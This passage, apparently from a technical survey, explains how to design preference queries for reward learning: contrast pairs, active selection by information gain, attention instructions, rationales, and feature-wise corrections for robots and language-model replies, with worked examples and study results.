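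This supports overlap, but it also raises a problem for contrast pairs. A pair that differs in only one feature always has a ratio of 1, so in Shubatt and Yang's model the person picks the better option at the same high rate however much they care about that feature. Their answer shows whether they want more candour, but not how strongly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, by contrast, a person with a weak preference often gives the opposite answer.

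Cataract replies may fall somewhere in between, since a reader can miss a sentence about disagreement more easily than a lower price. But if 73% of a group choose the candid reply, it may be that most of them want candour every time and the rest never want it. Asking each person several such questions would help distinguish this from a moderate preference that everyone shares. To measure how strong a preference for candour is, the designer will often have to make people choose between candour and something else they want.

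### Letting a program choose the next question

So far the designer has fixed the questions in advance. An adaptive method instead chooses each question based on the earlier answers. The program keeps a large collection of possible weights, each with a probability, and raises the probability of the ones that fit each new answer. It then searches for the question that should help most.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, did this with a rule called volume removal, which looks for the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of the possible weights. In a simulated driving task, it learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively. For a choice between two options, the rule gives each question a score:

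volume-removal score = 1 − (predicted chance of A)² − (predicted chance of B)²

The predicted chances are averages over all the weights the program still considers possible. The score is highest when both are 50%. That is appropriate when half the possible weights firmly predict A and half firmly predict B. But the score is just as high when every set of weights predicts a coin flip, as happens when the two options are identical. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the same option twice always achieves the maximum. They suggest that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at another question before finding one with identical options.

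Near-identical options have the same problem. If a robot could move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the rule might produce a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, speeds no one could tell apart.

Bıyık and colleagues recommend a different rule, called information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

The first term is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the person would find the question hard, so subtracting it removes the credit for coin flips. Both are in bits, and a fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Suppose the program knows that the respondent is either Mira or Tom, with equal probability:

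| Difference in (candour, length) | Mira chooses A | Tom chooses A | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 62% | 62% | 0.47 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 73% | 50% | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| (1, −1) | 82% | 38% | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Volume removal would choose the identical replies, while information gain would choose the (1, −1) pair, where Mira and Tom differ most.

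Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people using a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a mixed order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, participants ranked the features beforehand, which may have made their answers more consistent than usual. A later paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), also found that information gain led to faster learning with simulated users.

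However, choosing questions by information gain does not isolate a value. In the table, it selects the pair that varies both features, because the calculation assumes that people answer every question equally consistently. The (1, −1) pair would keep its advantage over (1, 0) unless consistency on it fell to about half. A designer who expects less reliable answers to harder questions should build that into the formula for choices. A designer can also target particular features by setting the program's starting probabilities, as Merker and colleagues did for features neglected in demonstrations.

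Another option is to charge a cost for questions that vary several features. Bıyık and colleagues tried a cost of this kind in simulations:

cost = constant − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

The program subtracts the penalty from the information gain and stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. In the Mira and Tom example, the (1, 0) pair now scores higher than (1, −1) because its second-largest difference is zero. The formula gives higher scores to pairs dominated by any one feature, so a designer studying candour would replace "largest feature difference" with the difference in candour. The designer would also have to decide how much weight to give the penalty and the information gain, because they are in different units.

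### Using active learning against spurious correlations

Adaptive questions should help with confounds. If earlier answers don't show whether candour or length mattered, the program can ask about a pair that separates them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested this in six simple grid worlds. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. Since the agent usually stops at the goal, a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal, and the trained agent may then stand still.

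Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranking of recorded runs from best to worst. It uses information gain to choose the next run to add, then collects comparisons until that run's place in the ranking is clear. If a new run is worse than the tenth-best of 30 runs and better than the eleventh-best, its order relative to the other 28 follows from the ranking. Repeatedly halving the list finds the new run's place in about five comparisons and gives 30 preferences.

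IMPEC scored higher on average than training on random pairs in all six worlds, but with only five training runs per world, the evidence was strong in just one. Choosing single pairs by information gain did no better than random selection overall, and had a lower average in four of the six worlds. Chen and colleagues also ran versions of IMPEC with parts removed, 25 times each, and counted how often the trained agent failed:

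| Method | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Full IMPEC | 2 |
| Without preferences worked out from the ranking | 3 |
| Without active selection | 4 |
| Information gain on single pairs, without a ranking | 6 |
| Random pairs | 6 |

These counts are too small to show which part matters most, but they don't suggest that information gain helps on its own. One likely reason is that the program could only choose among existing runs, and few of those showed an agent standing still away from the goal. A designer who suspects that still water is a confound could create such runs directly.

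One wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place in the ranking and produce many wrong preferences, and Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their simulated answers low. Training on random pairs instead still failed sometimes with six times as much preference data as IMPEC used, and became as stable as IMPEC only with ten times as much.

### Recent work on adaptive questions

Information gain is hard to use with the neural networks behind most current reward models. The program needs many plausible versions of the reward model to compare, and a large network has too many parameters to explore fully. A common shortcut is to train several networks and ask about the pair on which they disagree most. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead track uncertainty along a few directions in which the network's parameters can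 change. In simulated control tasks, their method needed about as many answers as the alternatives, or fewer, and ran much faster.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that people answer all questions equally well. In their model, answers are unreliable when two options are nearly identical or very different. They assume that each person has an ideal option in mind, and that judgements become noisier the further an option is from it. Choosing pairs by information gain then favours options a moderate distance apart, whereas under the usual model with constant noise it favours options as far apart as possible.

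This is closer to the survey evidence, but the distance between two options combines all their features into one number. Two replies could be a moderate distance apart whether they differ only in candour or slightly in every feature. The experiments tested how quickly the method learns, using simulations and one person's choices between text summaries. They did not test whether people find very different options hard to compare.

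*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a rule for choosing pairs of language model replies, along with a guarantee on how many answers the rule needs. Earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case, while this one adapts to the difficulty of each problem. Like the other methods, the rule is designed for learning the whole reward model from few answers, so a designer who wants to isolate one value still has to decide which pairs it may choose from.

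### Choosing how many features to vary

A designer who wants to learn about one value should vary only that value in each question, if everything else can be matched without making the replies unnatural. This loses no precision and makes each answer easier to interpret. If matching would make the replies unnatural, the designer can let one confound vary, so that it favours the reply with more of the target value in half the questions and the other reply in the rest.

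If nearly everyone gives the same answer to the one-feature pairs, more such pairs will add little information. The designer should then vary the target value against one other feature that people care about.

A designer who wants to estimate several weights should start with two varying features per question and use colour to draw attention to them. In the experiment by Jonker and colleagues, the two versions that combined overlap with colour got the most consistent answers. Shading did slightly better than highlighting, but it only suits features whose levels run from better to worse. To test whether another number of varying features is better, the designer can run a pilot that randomly assigns people to versions with one, two or more, then fit the same weights to all the groups and estimate each group's consistency. The version with the largest m × c² makes the best use of each answer.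 If two versions are close, the one with fewer varying features is safer, because its results depend less on people noticing every varying feature and on the reward being a weighted sum.

An adaptive program can then choose among the permitted questions. In a study of candour, for example, it could pick the topic and the size of the difference in candour, while every pair stays matched on length and warmth.

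## Telling people what to attend to and asking for their reasons

Matching two replies in length keeps length from affecting the choice, but a reader may still skim past the sentence that makes one of them candid. To help with this, the designer can tell people which feature to look at before they choose, and ask them afterward to state their reasons. Both steps take less work than writing matched replies because they can be used with whatever pairs the designer already has. But they depend on people being able to follow the instruction and knowing why they chose as they did.

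### What an instruction has to do

Suppose a researcher keeps the original cataract pair, in which reply A is more candid and fifty words longer, and asks people to consider only whether each reply says that surgeons disagree. The formula multiplies each feature's weight by the attention it receives. Someone who follows the instruction perfectly gives length no attention, and someone who half follows it gives length half the usual attention. The last two columns of the table show the weight on candour that the researcher would infer by assuming everyone complied.

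| Query | Mira chooses A | Tom chooses A | Inferred weight, Mira | Inferred weight, Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), instruction ignored | 62% | 62% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1), instruction half followed | 68% | 56% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1), instruction fully followed | 73% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0), no instruction | 73% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

The error is the weight on length multiplied by the attention people still give it, and their answers don't show how much attention that is. The matched pair gives the right weights without relying on people to ignore length.

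But matching can't make people notice the difference that remains. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates choices that are hard because the options are close in value from choices that are hard because the difference is hidden. In both cases, people pick each option about half the time, and a standard reward model treats both as near-indifference. In the paper's model, the number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so raising attention from half to full helps as much as collecting four times as many answers.

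Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose reply A is better than B, B is better than C, and people compare each pair equally often. A's advantages are hard to spot, so A beats B only 53% of the time and C only 55%. B and C have similar wording, which makes C's fault stand out, so B beats C 73% of the time. The better reply in each pair wins most of the time, but a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because B has the most wins overall.

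### Finding what earlier teaching missed

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues combined an instruction with better-chosen pairs. A person first gives their robot a few demonstrations of carrying a cup of coffee across a table. The person may keep the cup upright and away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to someone else. The program has to work out which features it learned badly from the demonstrations and then ask about those.

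It takes its diagnosis from an earlier method by the same team. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) reasoned that a feature people are trying to control should vary little from one demonstration to the next. Their program compares each feature's variation with its variation in simulated demonstrations, where the demonstrator either controlled the feature or ignored it. High variation could mean that the person doesn't care about the feature or that they didn't attend to it, so the program also asks a language model whether a typical person would consider the feature necessary for the task.

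This sorts the features into three groups, and the program sets its starting belief, or prior, separately for each:

| Group | How the program recognises it | Starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Relevant, and varies little across demonstrations | Keep the estimate from the demonstrations and its uncertainty |
| Neglected | Relevant, but varies widely | Discard the estimate and treat all weights as equally plausible |
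| Irrelevant | The language model judges it unnecessary | Assume a weight near zero |

For the irrelevant features, the strength of the assumption depends on how often the language model gives the same verdict when the program asks ten times:

precision = share of "irrelevant" verdicts × median precision of the well-taught features

Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision means a confident belief. If distance from an apple is judged irrelevant in nine of the ten verdicts, and the well-taught features have a median precision of 25, the weight on that distance gets a precision of 22.5. The program then treats the weight as likely to be within about 0.2 of zero, on a scale where no weight can exceed 1.

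A designer studying personal values should be careful with this step. The language model estimates what a typical person would want, so if someone had an unusual concern about the apple, the program would start by giving that concern a low probability. Later answers could correct this, but the program selects queries by information gain, which favours features whose relevance is uncertain, so it would rarely ask about the apple.

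Once the program has found a neglected feature, it can name that feature in its instructions. In the study, the instruction told people that the robot was uncertain about, for example, distance to the laptop, and asked them to "focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The program then assumes that people comply, so it sets the attention on every other feature to zero in the choice formula.

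Two movements that match on the named feature now give the program no information, so it looks for pairs that differ on that feature. The pairs don't need to match on anything else, because the formula assumes that people ignore the other features. The instruction isolates the named feature, as overlap does in a contrast pair.

### What the simulations showed

Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee task and a second one, in which the robot carried a utensil past a stove and a person. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The program received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, then issued its queries. The researchers then took the 20 test movements that the learned weights rated highest and scored them using the true weights.

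The new prior outperformed the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. Its largest lead was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance from the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only shrank the irrelevant weights did better than the standard method but worse than the full prior. This suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading estimates for the neglected features. The standard method has to use its first queries to correct those estimates.

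If the program mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one and discards its estimate of that feature, it loses good information and performs worse until new answers replace what was lost.

Adding the instruction had mixed results. With two neglected features, performance stayed close to that of the same prior without an instruction. With one neglected feature, it peaked after a few queries and then declined. The program requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, so as guided answers accumulate and the weight on the named feature grows, the other weights have to shrink. If the named feature's weight reaches 0.9, for example, no other weight can exceed 0.44. The guided answers contain no information about whether the other weights should shrink that much, because the simulated people ignored those features when answering.

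The same problem would affect a study of candour. A hundred answers from people who consider only candour can show that they want it, but not how much length or warmth they would give up for it. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instruction as the program learns more about the named feature, but they have not tested this.

### The 12-person study

In the user study, twelve people each completed four versions of the coffee task, with the standard or the new prior and with or without the instruction. In each version, they answered ten queries about a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten about one that had neglected the person. A simulated demonstrator supplied the faulty teaching, so everyone started from the same point. The program updated its beliefs after every answer.

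Both the prior (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001) and the instruction (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) greatly improved the learned reward. Using both gave a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002). With the instruction, people found the queries easier and understood their purpose better, and their workload ratings fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100. However, they did not clearly prefer having the instruction. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

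Two of the four versions come close to directly comparing an instruction with better pairs. One used the new prior without the instruction, and the other used the instruction with the standard prior. Each did better than the standard method, and Merker and colleagues found no difference between them (p = 0.976). Twelve people are too few to show that the two are equivalent. The new prior also doesn't match the other features within each pair, so the study did not test true contrast pairs.

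Other parts of the design make the results hard to apply to people's own values. The researchers told participants the four objectives, including staying away from the laptop, and repeated them before each version. Someone who has just heard that the mug should stay away from the laptop, and then reads that distance to the laptop is what matters in this query, has little left to decide. The study shows that people can apply an assigned goal more reliably when reminded of it. When people are giving their own opinions, the same instruction could also suggest that the named feature ought to matter. The program also received the correct split of features, so the study did not test its diagnosis.

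Some of the instruction's effect may come from how the program interprets people's answers rather than from the answers themselves. In their earlier study, Merker and colleagues had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. When the robot first named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any guidance, they lowered it by 0.018. However, the program treated the demonstrations as mainly about the named feature only when it had given the explanation. Without that treatment, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same treatment to every group, the differences between groups were no longer significant. The newer method also changes how the program interprets answers whenever it gives an instruction, so the newer study can't separate the two effects.

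### Asking which feature decided the choice

Researchers can ask people the reason for a choice without telling them beforehand what to attend to. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways a simulated car could drive and asked which they preferred. They then asked which of seven features, including speed and distance to other cars, was most responsible for that preference.

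The program treats this second answer as further evidence about the weights. Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the size of the difference between the options, and people are more likely to name a feature that contributes more:

probability of naming a feature = e^(s × its contribution) / sum of e^(s × contribution) over all features

Here s is how consistently people identify the feature that mattered. The formula works best if each feature is defined so that the person prefers more of it, so for Mira the researcher would replace length with brevity, at a weight of 0.5. On the (1, 1) pair, candour then contributes 1 and brevity 0.5 for Mira, while candour contributes 0 and length 0.5 for Tom. With s at 1, Mira names candour 62% of the time and Tom 38%. Their choices on this pair are identical, so collecting more of them would not help the researcher tell Mira and Tom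 apart, but their rationales do.

In a small pilot, choice consistency was 1.6 when people only compared options and 5.65 when they also named a feature. Information rises with the square of consistency, so each choice between options a person values almost equally would give about 12 times as much. But the program also selected different pairs for the two methods. When it asked for a feature, it favoured pairs that differed on very few features so that the answers would be useful. Basu and colleagues suggest this may have made the choices easier, so the pilot supports using simple pairs as much as it supports asking for reasons.

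In the main study, ten students answered 20 queries of each kind. In new driving situations, they chose the behaviour learned from comparisons and rationales over the behaviour learned from comparisons alone 74% of the time. However, students gave two answers to each query with a rationale, so the two methods used the same number of queries but not the same effort.

Basu and colleagues also let people say "I don't know" when asked for the feature. In a simulation with one set of true weights, this raised the probability that the program assigned to nearly correct weights from about 0.6 to 0.8. Forced answers from unsure people had mostly added noise. Oddly, performance fell sharply when the program chose its queries by predicting who would say "I don't know". A designer should offer the option but need not choose queries based on who is likely to use it.

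### Learning from what people leave out

When a person explains a choice by naming two features, Peng and colleagues also treat the omission of the others as evidence. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, a mushroom collector will probably conclude that its weight didn't matter.

Their method turns that conclusion into extra training data. Suppose a person compares two mushrooms, each described by two numbers:

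- The first mushroom is (0, 1) and the second is (10, 2).
- The person prefers the first and says that the first number, perhaps the amount of poison, decided it.
- The program swaps the second number between the mushrooms, which gives (0, 2) and (10, 1).
- It adds this new pair to the data with the same label, so that the first mushroom is still the better one.

The difference vector is (−10, −1) in the original pair and (−10, 1) in the new one. The two features differ in the same direction in the first pair and in opposite directions in the second, so their correlation across the two pairs is zero. This is the balanced design from the previous section, except that the program writes the second answer itself. In the cataract example, if someone chooses reply A and says it was because A admits that surgeons disagree, the program turns the (1, 1) pair into a (1, −1) pair and again records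 the candid reply as the winner.

If someone names one of six features as their reason, the program can swap any combination of the other five, which gives up to 31 extra pairs from one answer. These pairs aren't independent, because a mistaken reason would put the same error into all of them.

Peng and colleagues combined the swap with direct questions about individual features, such as which mushroom's colour the person prefers. They tested this with 36 people in three equal groups. The first group compared whole mushrooms, the second also compared each feature, and the third did both and described in words which features mattered. Each person answered 30 queries. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models, especially when only one of the six features affected the mushroom's value.

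People in the last group reported no more difficulty describing their preferences, and no more frustration, than people who only compared whole mushrooms. The group that compared every feature without giving a description did find it harder and took longer. With 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest increase in effort.

Peng and colleagues taught participants a scoring rule for calculating each mushroom's tastiness, so the participants could read the relevant features off the rule and were not reporting their own tastes. The study therefore shows that accurate rationales are useful, but not that people can give them for real preferences.

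### Rationales in ordinary language

The methods above need a list of features, which is often unavailable when a program learns directly from images or text. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, by Minjune Hwang and colleagues, presents ReCouPLe, a method that accepts a reason written as an ordinary phrase, such as "the cube is larger".

A neural network turns each robot movement into a list of numbers, and a language model turns the rationale into another list of the same length. Each list gives a direction in space, and ReCouPLe splits the movement into a part along the rationale's direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

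part along the rationale = (movement · rationale) / (rationale · rationale) × rationale

The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the movement is (3, 1) and the rationale is (1, 1), the dot product of the movement with the rationale is 4, and that of the rationale with itself is 2. The part of the movement along the rationale is therefore 4/2 times (1, 1), which is (2, 2), and the remainder is (1, −1). Each part contributes separately to the movement's reward.

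Training then makes the part along the rationale explain the person's choice. A strict version of ReCouPLe also pushes the two remainders towards equal rewards, so they can't affect the choice. This resembles building a contrast pair inside the reward model, because it equalises the effects of everything except the stated reason without changing the movements themselves. A looser version lets the remainders differ, as long as the stated reason makes a bigger difference.

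Hwang and colleagues tested this with a deliberate confound. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when it had to place it. They then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model still gave a higher reward to the movement with the larger cube.

| Reward model | Picking up, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
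|---|---|---|
| Choices only, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Choices only, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Rationales as an extra training signal | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% |

With the original colours, every model scored at least 94%. The method in the third row, adapted from Peng and colleagues, and the looser version both barely improved on choices alone. So the benefit came from stopping the other differences from explaining the choice, not just from having a rationale. Removing that constraint lowered average accuracy after the swap from about 87% to 73%. In a test with four tasks, however, the strict version scored 86.0% on pulling the cube, slightly below the 86.7% of a model trained on choices alone.

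A designer may not need a rationale for every answer. With rationales for only a quarter of the training pairs, the strict version still scored 78.3% on picking up. Using sixteen different phrasings, such as "the cube is bigger", raised its score from 82.0% to 86.7%.

All these rationales were synthetic, though. A program attached the correct one to each pair, so nobody had to work out the reason for their own choice. The cubes' size was also the only reason for any choice, which suits the strict version. In a second set of tasks, which is closer to real use, the program sampled rationales from several features according to how much each contributed. On a task not used in training, accuracy rose from 54.7% with choices alone to 66.3% with the strict version and 62.7% with the looser one. People may also give reasons that had little to do with their choice, which these tasks don't test.

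Other researchers have extended the idea. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a robot's reward model to predict both the choice and a reason label, such as safety or smoothness. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train language models that write a critique before judging two replies. A model can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning, so they also reward it for writing critiques similar to people's. This did better than rewarding correct verdicts alone, but it depends on people explaining well what separates the replies.

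### Naming a criterion does not isolate it

Earlier evidence shows that people can find it hard to judge one named feature on its own. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers to check chatbot replies for specific faults, including factual errors, irrelevance and self-contradiction. They asked the workers to judge each fault separately where possible. For factual errors, they told the workers to look things up and to ignore what the user had requested.

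One test showed workers a reply that the chatbot had written for a different request. As expected, they rated it low on relevance. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although a mismatch with the request affects neither factuality nor consistency. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then let it affect each separate judgement.

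In another experiment, hidden instructions made chatbots write in a cautious or an assertive style. The researchers themselves checked a sample of the replies to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out replies where the chatbot refused to answer.

| Style of reply | Crowdworkers found factual errors | Researchers found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
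| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the styles in opposite orders. Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious replies, while the researchers found the fewest there, partly because those replies were shorter and made fewer claims. In assertive replies, crowdworkers found errors at only about a tenth of the researchers' rate.

This could seriously mislead a study of honesty. Suppose a designer wants to measure how much people value accuracy and asks them to consider only accuracy when comparing the two cataract replies. The reply that mentions disagreement sounds less sure, so people may judge it less accurate and reject it, even though both give the same advice. The designer would record a preference for accuracy, although the answers partly reflect a reaction to how sure each reply sounds.

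The researchers' own checks are imperfect, and the hidden instructions probably changed more than assertiveness, but those problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap probably arises because people notice a confident tone immediately but have to make an effort to check a fact. In the robot studies, people could see how close the cup came to the laptop. An instruction is therefore more likely to work for a feature people can observe directly, such as whether a reply says that surgeons disagree, than for one they have to investigate. For accuracy, the designer should match the replies' tone or give people the facts.

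Naming features can also change judgements that are meant to be general. Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings from workers who had just checked for a list of faults and from others who had never seen the list. The first group's overall ratings were more closely related to almost every listed fault. So a designer who wants both a natural choice and a rationale should ask for the choice first. Even this works only for the first query, because people who expect to explain themselves may look for something to explain in the next one. Participants in the driving study by Basu and colleagues felt that naming features had improved their comparisons, which may help in teaching a car but changes what the choices measure.

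### Whether an unmentioned feature is irrelevant

The swap that Peng and colleagues use depends on why a person didn't mention a feature. Someone who explains a choice without mentioning length may not care about it, or may have overlooked it, taken it for granted, or given only the reason that mattered most. The replies may also have been equally long.

The swapped label can be right even when the unmentioned features matter, as long as the named features contribute more to the choice. Mira, for example, would usually choose the candid reply whether it was longer or shorter. However, someone with weights of 1 on candour and 1.5 on length might choose reply A and mention only its candour. After the swap, A is the shorter reply, and this person would choose it only 38% of the time, but the program would still record A as the winner.

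A correct label can also teach the program the wrong weight. Suppose Mira chooses the candid reply when it is longer, and the program adds a copy of that example in which the candid reply is shorter and she still chooses it. The two answers balance and suggest that length has no effect on her choice. The program can learn that she dislikes length only from occasions when she chooses the shorter reply and says why.

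Peng and colleagues distinguish two conclusions a program could draw from a person's silence about a feature: that it never matters to them, or only that it didn't matter for the values in this pair. They chose the narrower one and swapped only values that appear in the pair. This is sensible, since someone who ignores a difference of ten words may care about a difference of five hundred.

Survey researchers call skipping features attribute non-attendance. *Demand for Crop Insurance in Developing Countries* notes that analysts typically assume an ignored feature is worth nothing to the person. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* tries to distinguish ignoring a feature from having different tastes. Researchers can ask people which features they ignored or infer it from their choices. According to *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country*,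 the evidence does not settle which method is better.

People may value features that they ignore when answering a survey. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences* reports a survey about livestock markets. One statistical model estimated that 77% of people considered only the market fee and ignored facilities such as fencing and a veterinary clinic. After a reminder to pay attention, the estimate fell to 49%. If people had ignored the facilities because they didn't value them, the reminder should have made little difference. The estimates depend on the model, but in another model the share of people considering every feature also rose, from 6% to 18%.

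The earlier robot study by Merker and colleagues shows how a question can produce silence. When the robot named one feature, people varied more on the features it had not named, although the researchers had told them that all four mattered. They had probably relaxed because the robot seemed to need help with only one thing. A program that treated this variation as indifference would learn to neglect features that people still cared about. The same could happen with text. If a designer asks people to focus on candour and they don't mention length, their silence is evidence that they followed the instruction, but little evidence of whether they care about length.

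After an open question about what made the difference, a designer can name the features the person left out and ask whether each one mattered, with "I don't know" as an option. Merker and colleagues propose something similar for robots, which would name the uncertain features and ask whether they matter before requesting more demonstrations. People may still misjudge their own reasons, so the designer should also include some pairs that match in candour and differ in length. On a (0, 1) pair, Mira would choose the longer reply 38% of the time, whether or not she had mentioned length.

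## Asking for corrections one feature at a time

Corrections often change features that the person didn't mean to change. A surgeon who deletes a hedge from a reply also shortens the reply, and someone who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop may accidentally raise the arm too, because its joints move together. A program that learns from the whole correction also learns from these unintended changes.

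### The rule for learning from a correction

A push on a robot arm lasts only a moment, so the program first has to work out what path the person wanted. Losey and colleagues bend the planned path smoothly towards the push and keep its start and end fixed. The program then compares the features of the two paths and moves its weights along the difference:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × (features of corrected path − features of original path)

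The rule comes from choosing weights that maximize how far the corrected path scores above the original, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The learning rate sets how far one correction moves the weights.

Suppose a robot carrying coffee already has a weight of −0.5 on height, so it keeps the cup low, but has no weight on distance from the laptop. A person pushes the arm sideways and accidentally lifts it a little. The learning rate is 0.5.

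| | Distance from laptop | Height above table |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the push | 0 | −0.5 |
| Change caused by the push | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Weight after updating both features | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Weight after updating only the distance | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Updating both features teaches the right lesson about the laptop but weakens the weight on height, which was already correct. Five such pushes would bring that weight to zero, and the person would then have to push the cup back down to restore it.

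The same thing happens with text. If someone replaces sixty words of reassurance in a cataract reply with a ten-word statement that surgeons disagree, candour rises by one unit and length falls by one. Starting from zero, the rule gives weights of 0.5 on candour and −0.5 on length. Both have the right sign for Mira, who prefers short replies. A person who values candour and likes long replies could make the same edit, and the program would give length a negative weight when it should be positive.

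### Updating one feature at a time

In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues assumed that a person means to change only one feature at any given moment. Their program considers how the robot's best path would change if each weight changed on its own, then picks the feature whose predicted change best matches the correction. Computing those predictions takes too long while someone is pushing, so the researchers assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The choice then becomes very simple:

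feature to update = the feature that the correction changed most

In the coffee example, distance changed by 0.6 and height by 0.2, so the program updates only the distance.

Which feature changed most depends on the units. The edit to the cataract reply changed candour and length equally, by one unit each. If the researcher had counted length in units of 25 words, length would have changed by two units and the program would have updated the wrong weight. Losey and colleagues scale their features to be equally sensitive. A designer working with text could divide each feature by how much it typically varies across people's edits, but no scaling helps when the accidental change is larger than the intended one.

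The researchers first tried the method on simulated people. When the person corrected the robot perfectly, it made no difference whether the program updated one feature or all of them. When the person was clumsy and tended to pull the cup towards themselves while lowering it, the robot needed correcting during an average of 5.24 time steps if the program updated all the features and 3.56 if it updated one at a time.

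They then asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm as it carried a cup. In one task, the robot held the cup at the right angle but too high. In the other, both height and angle were wrong. Each person did both tasks with both versions of the program, after seeing the path the robot should take and hearing how each version learned. The table compares the two versions.

| Outcome | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
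|---|---|---|
| Learned weights close to the intended ones | No clear difference | One at a time better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | One at a time better | One at a time better |
| Cup height on the final learned path | All at once better | One at a time better |
| Fewer updates in the wrong direction | One at a time better | One at a time better |

People also felt that the one-at-a-time robot understood their corrections better and that they had to undo fewer mistakes. But they did not spend less time or use less force correcting it, and they did not rate their teaching as more successful.

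The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reprinted the original abstract, in which the researchers stress the benefit of the one-at-a-time rule for tasks that involve changing several features. In those tasks, people do mean to change two things, and the rule ignores one of them when both are changed at once. If someone deliberately moves the cup away from the laptop by 0.6 and down by 0.4, the rule discards the second change. But the program chooses a feature again at each moment, so the person can fix the distance first and the height next. In this study, repeating a correction seems to have been less trouble than undoing accidental changes.

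The worse result for height in the simpler task is harder to explain. People may sometimes have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the program would have ignored the part of the push they intended. Losey and colleagues conclude only that the method's value is unclear when a single feature needs correcting. A designer studying one value would usually set up that situation, so the study only weakly supports using the rule there.

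Treating each correction separately also loses information when several belong together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) makes this objection and proposes learning from the whole sequence. For example, a person who pushes the cup away from the laptop and then pulls it partway back has shown roughly how far away it should be, which neither correction shows alone.

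A correction may also concern a feature that isn't on the list. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the program estimates how well its known features explain a correction. If they explain it poorly, the program keeps its weights unchanged and prompts the person to teach it a new feature. This seems better than picking the known feature that changed most, because someone who edits a reply to make it kinder may change its candour and length only as a side effect.

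### Asking people to demonstrate a neglected feature

A program can also look for gaps in what it has learned and ask people to fill them. In Merker and colleagues' *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the program asks about features that show suspiciously wide variation across a person's demonstrations.

The comparison with simulated demonstrators gives a probability that the person neglected each feature. If the observed variation in laptop distance is nine times as likely from someone who ignored the laptop as from someone who didn't, and both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is 90%. The program calculates a probability for every combination of neglected features (16 for a task with four features) and picks the most probable one.

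It then tells the person that it is "uncertain how to handle" the feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It treats the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature, and the original ones as evidence mainly about the others.

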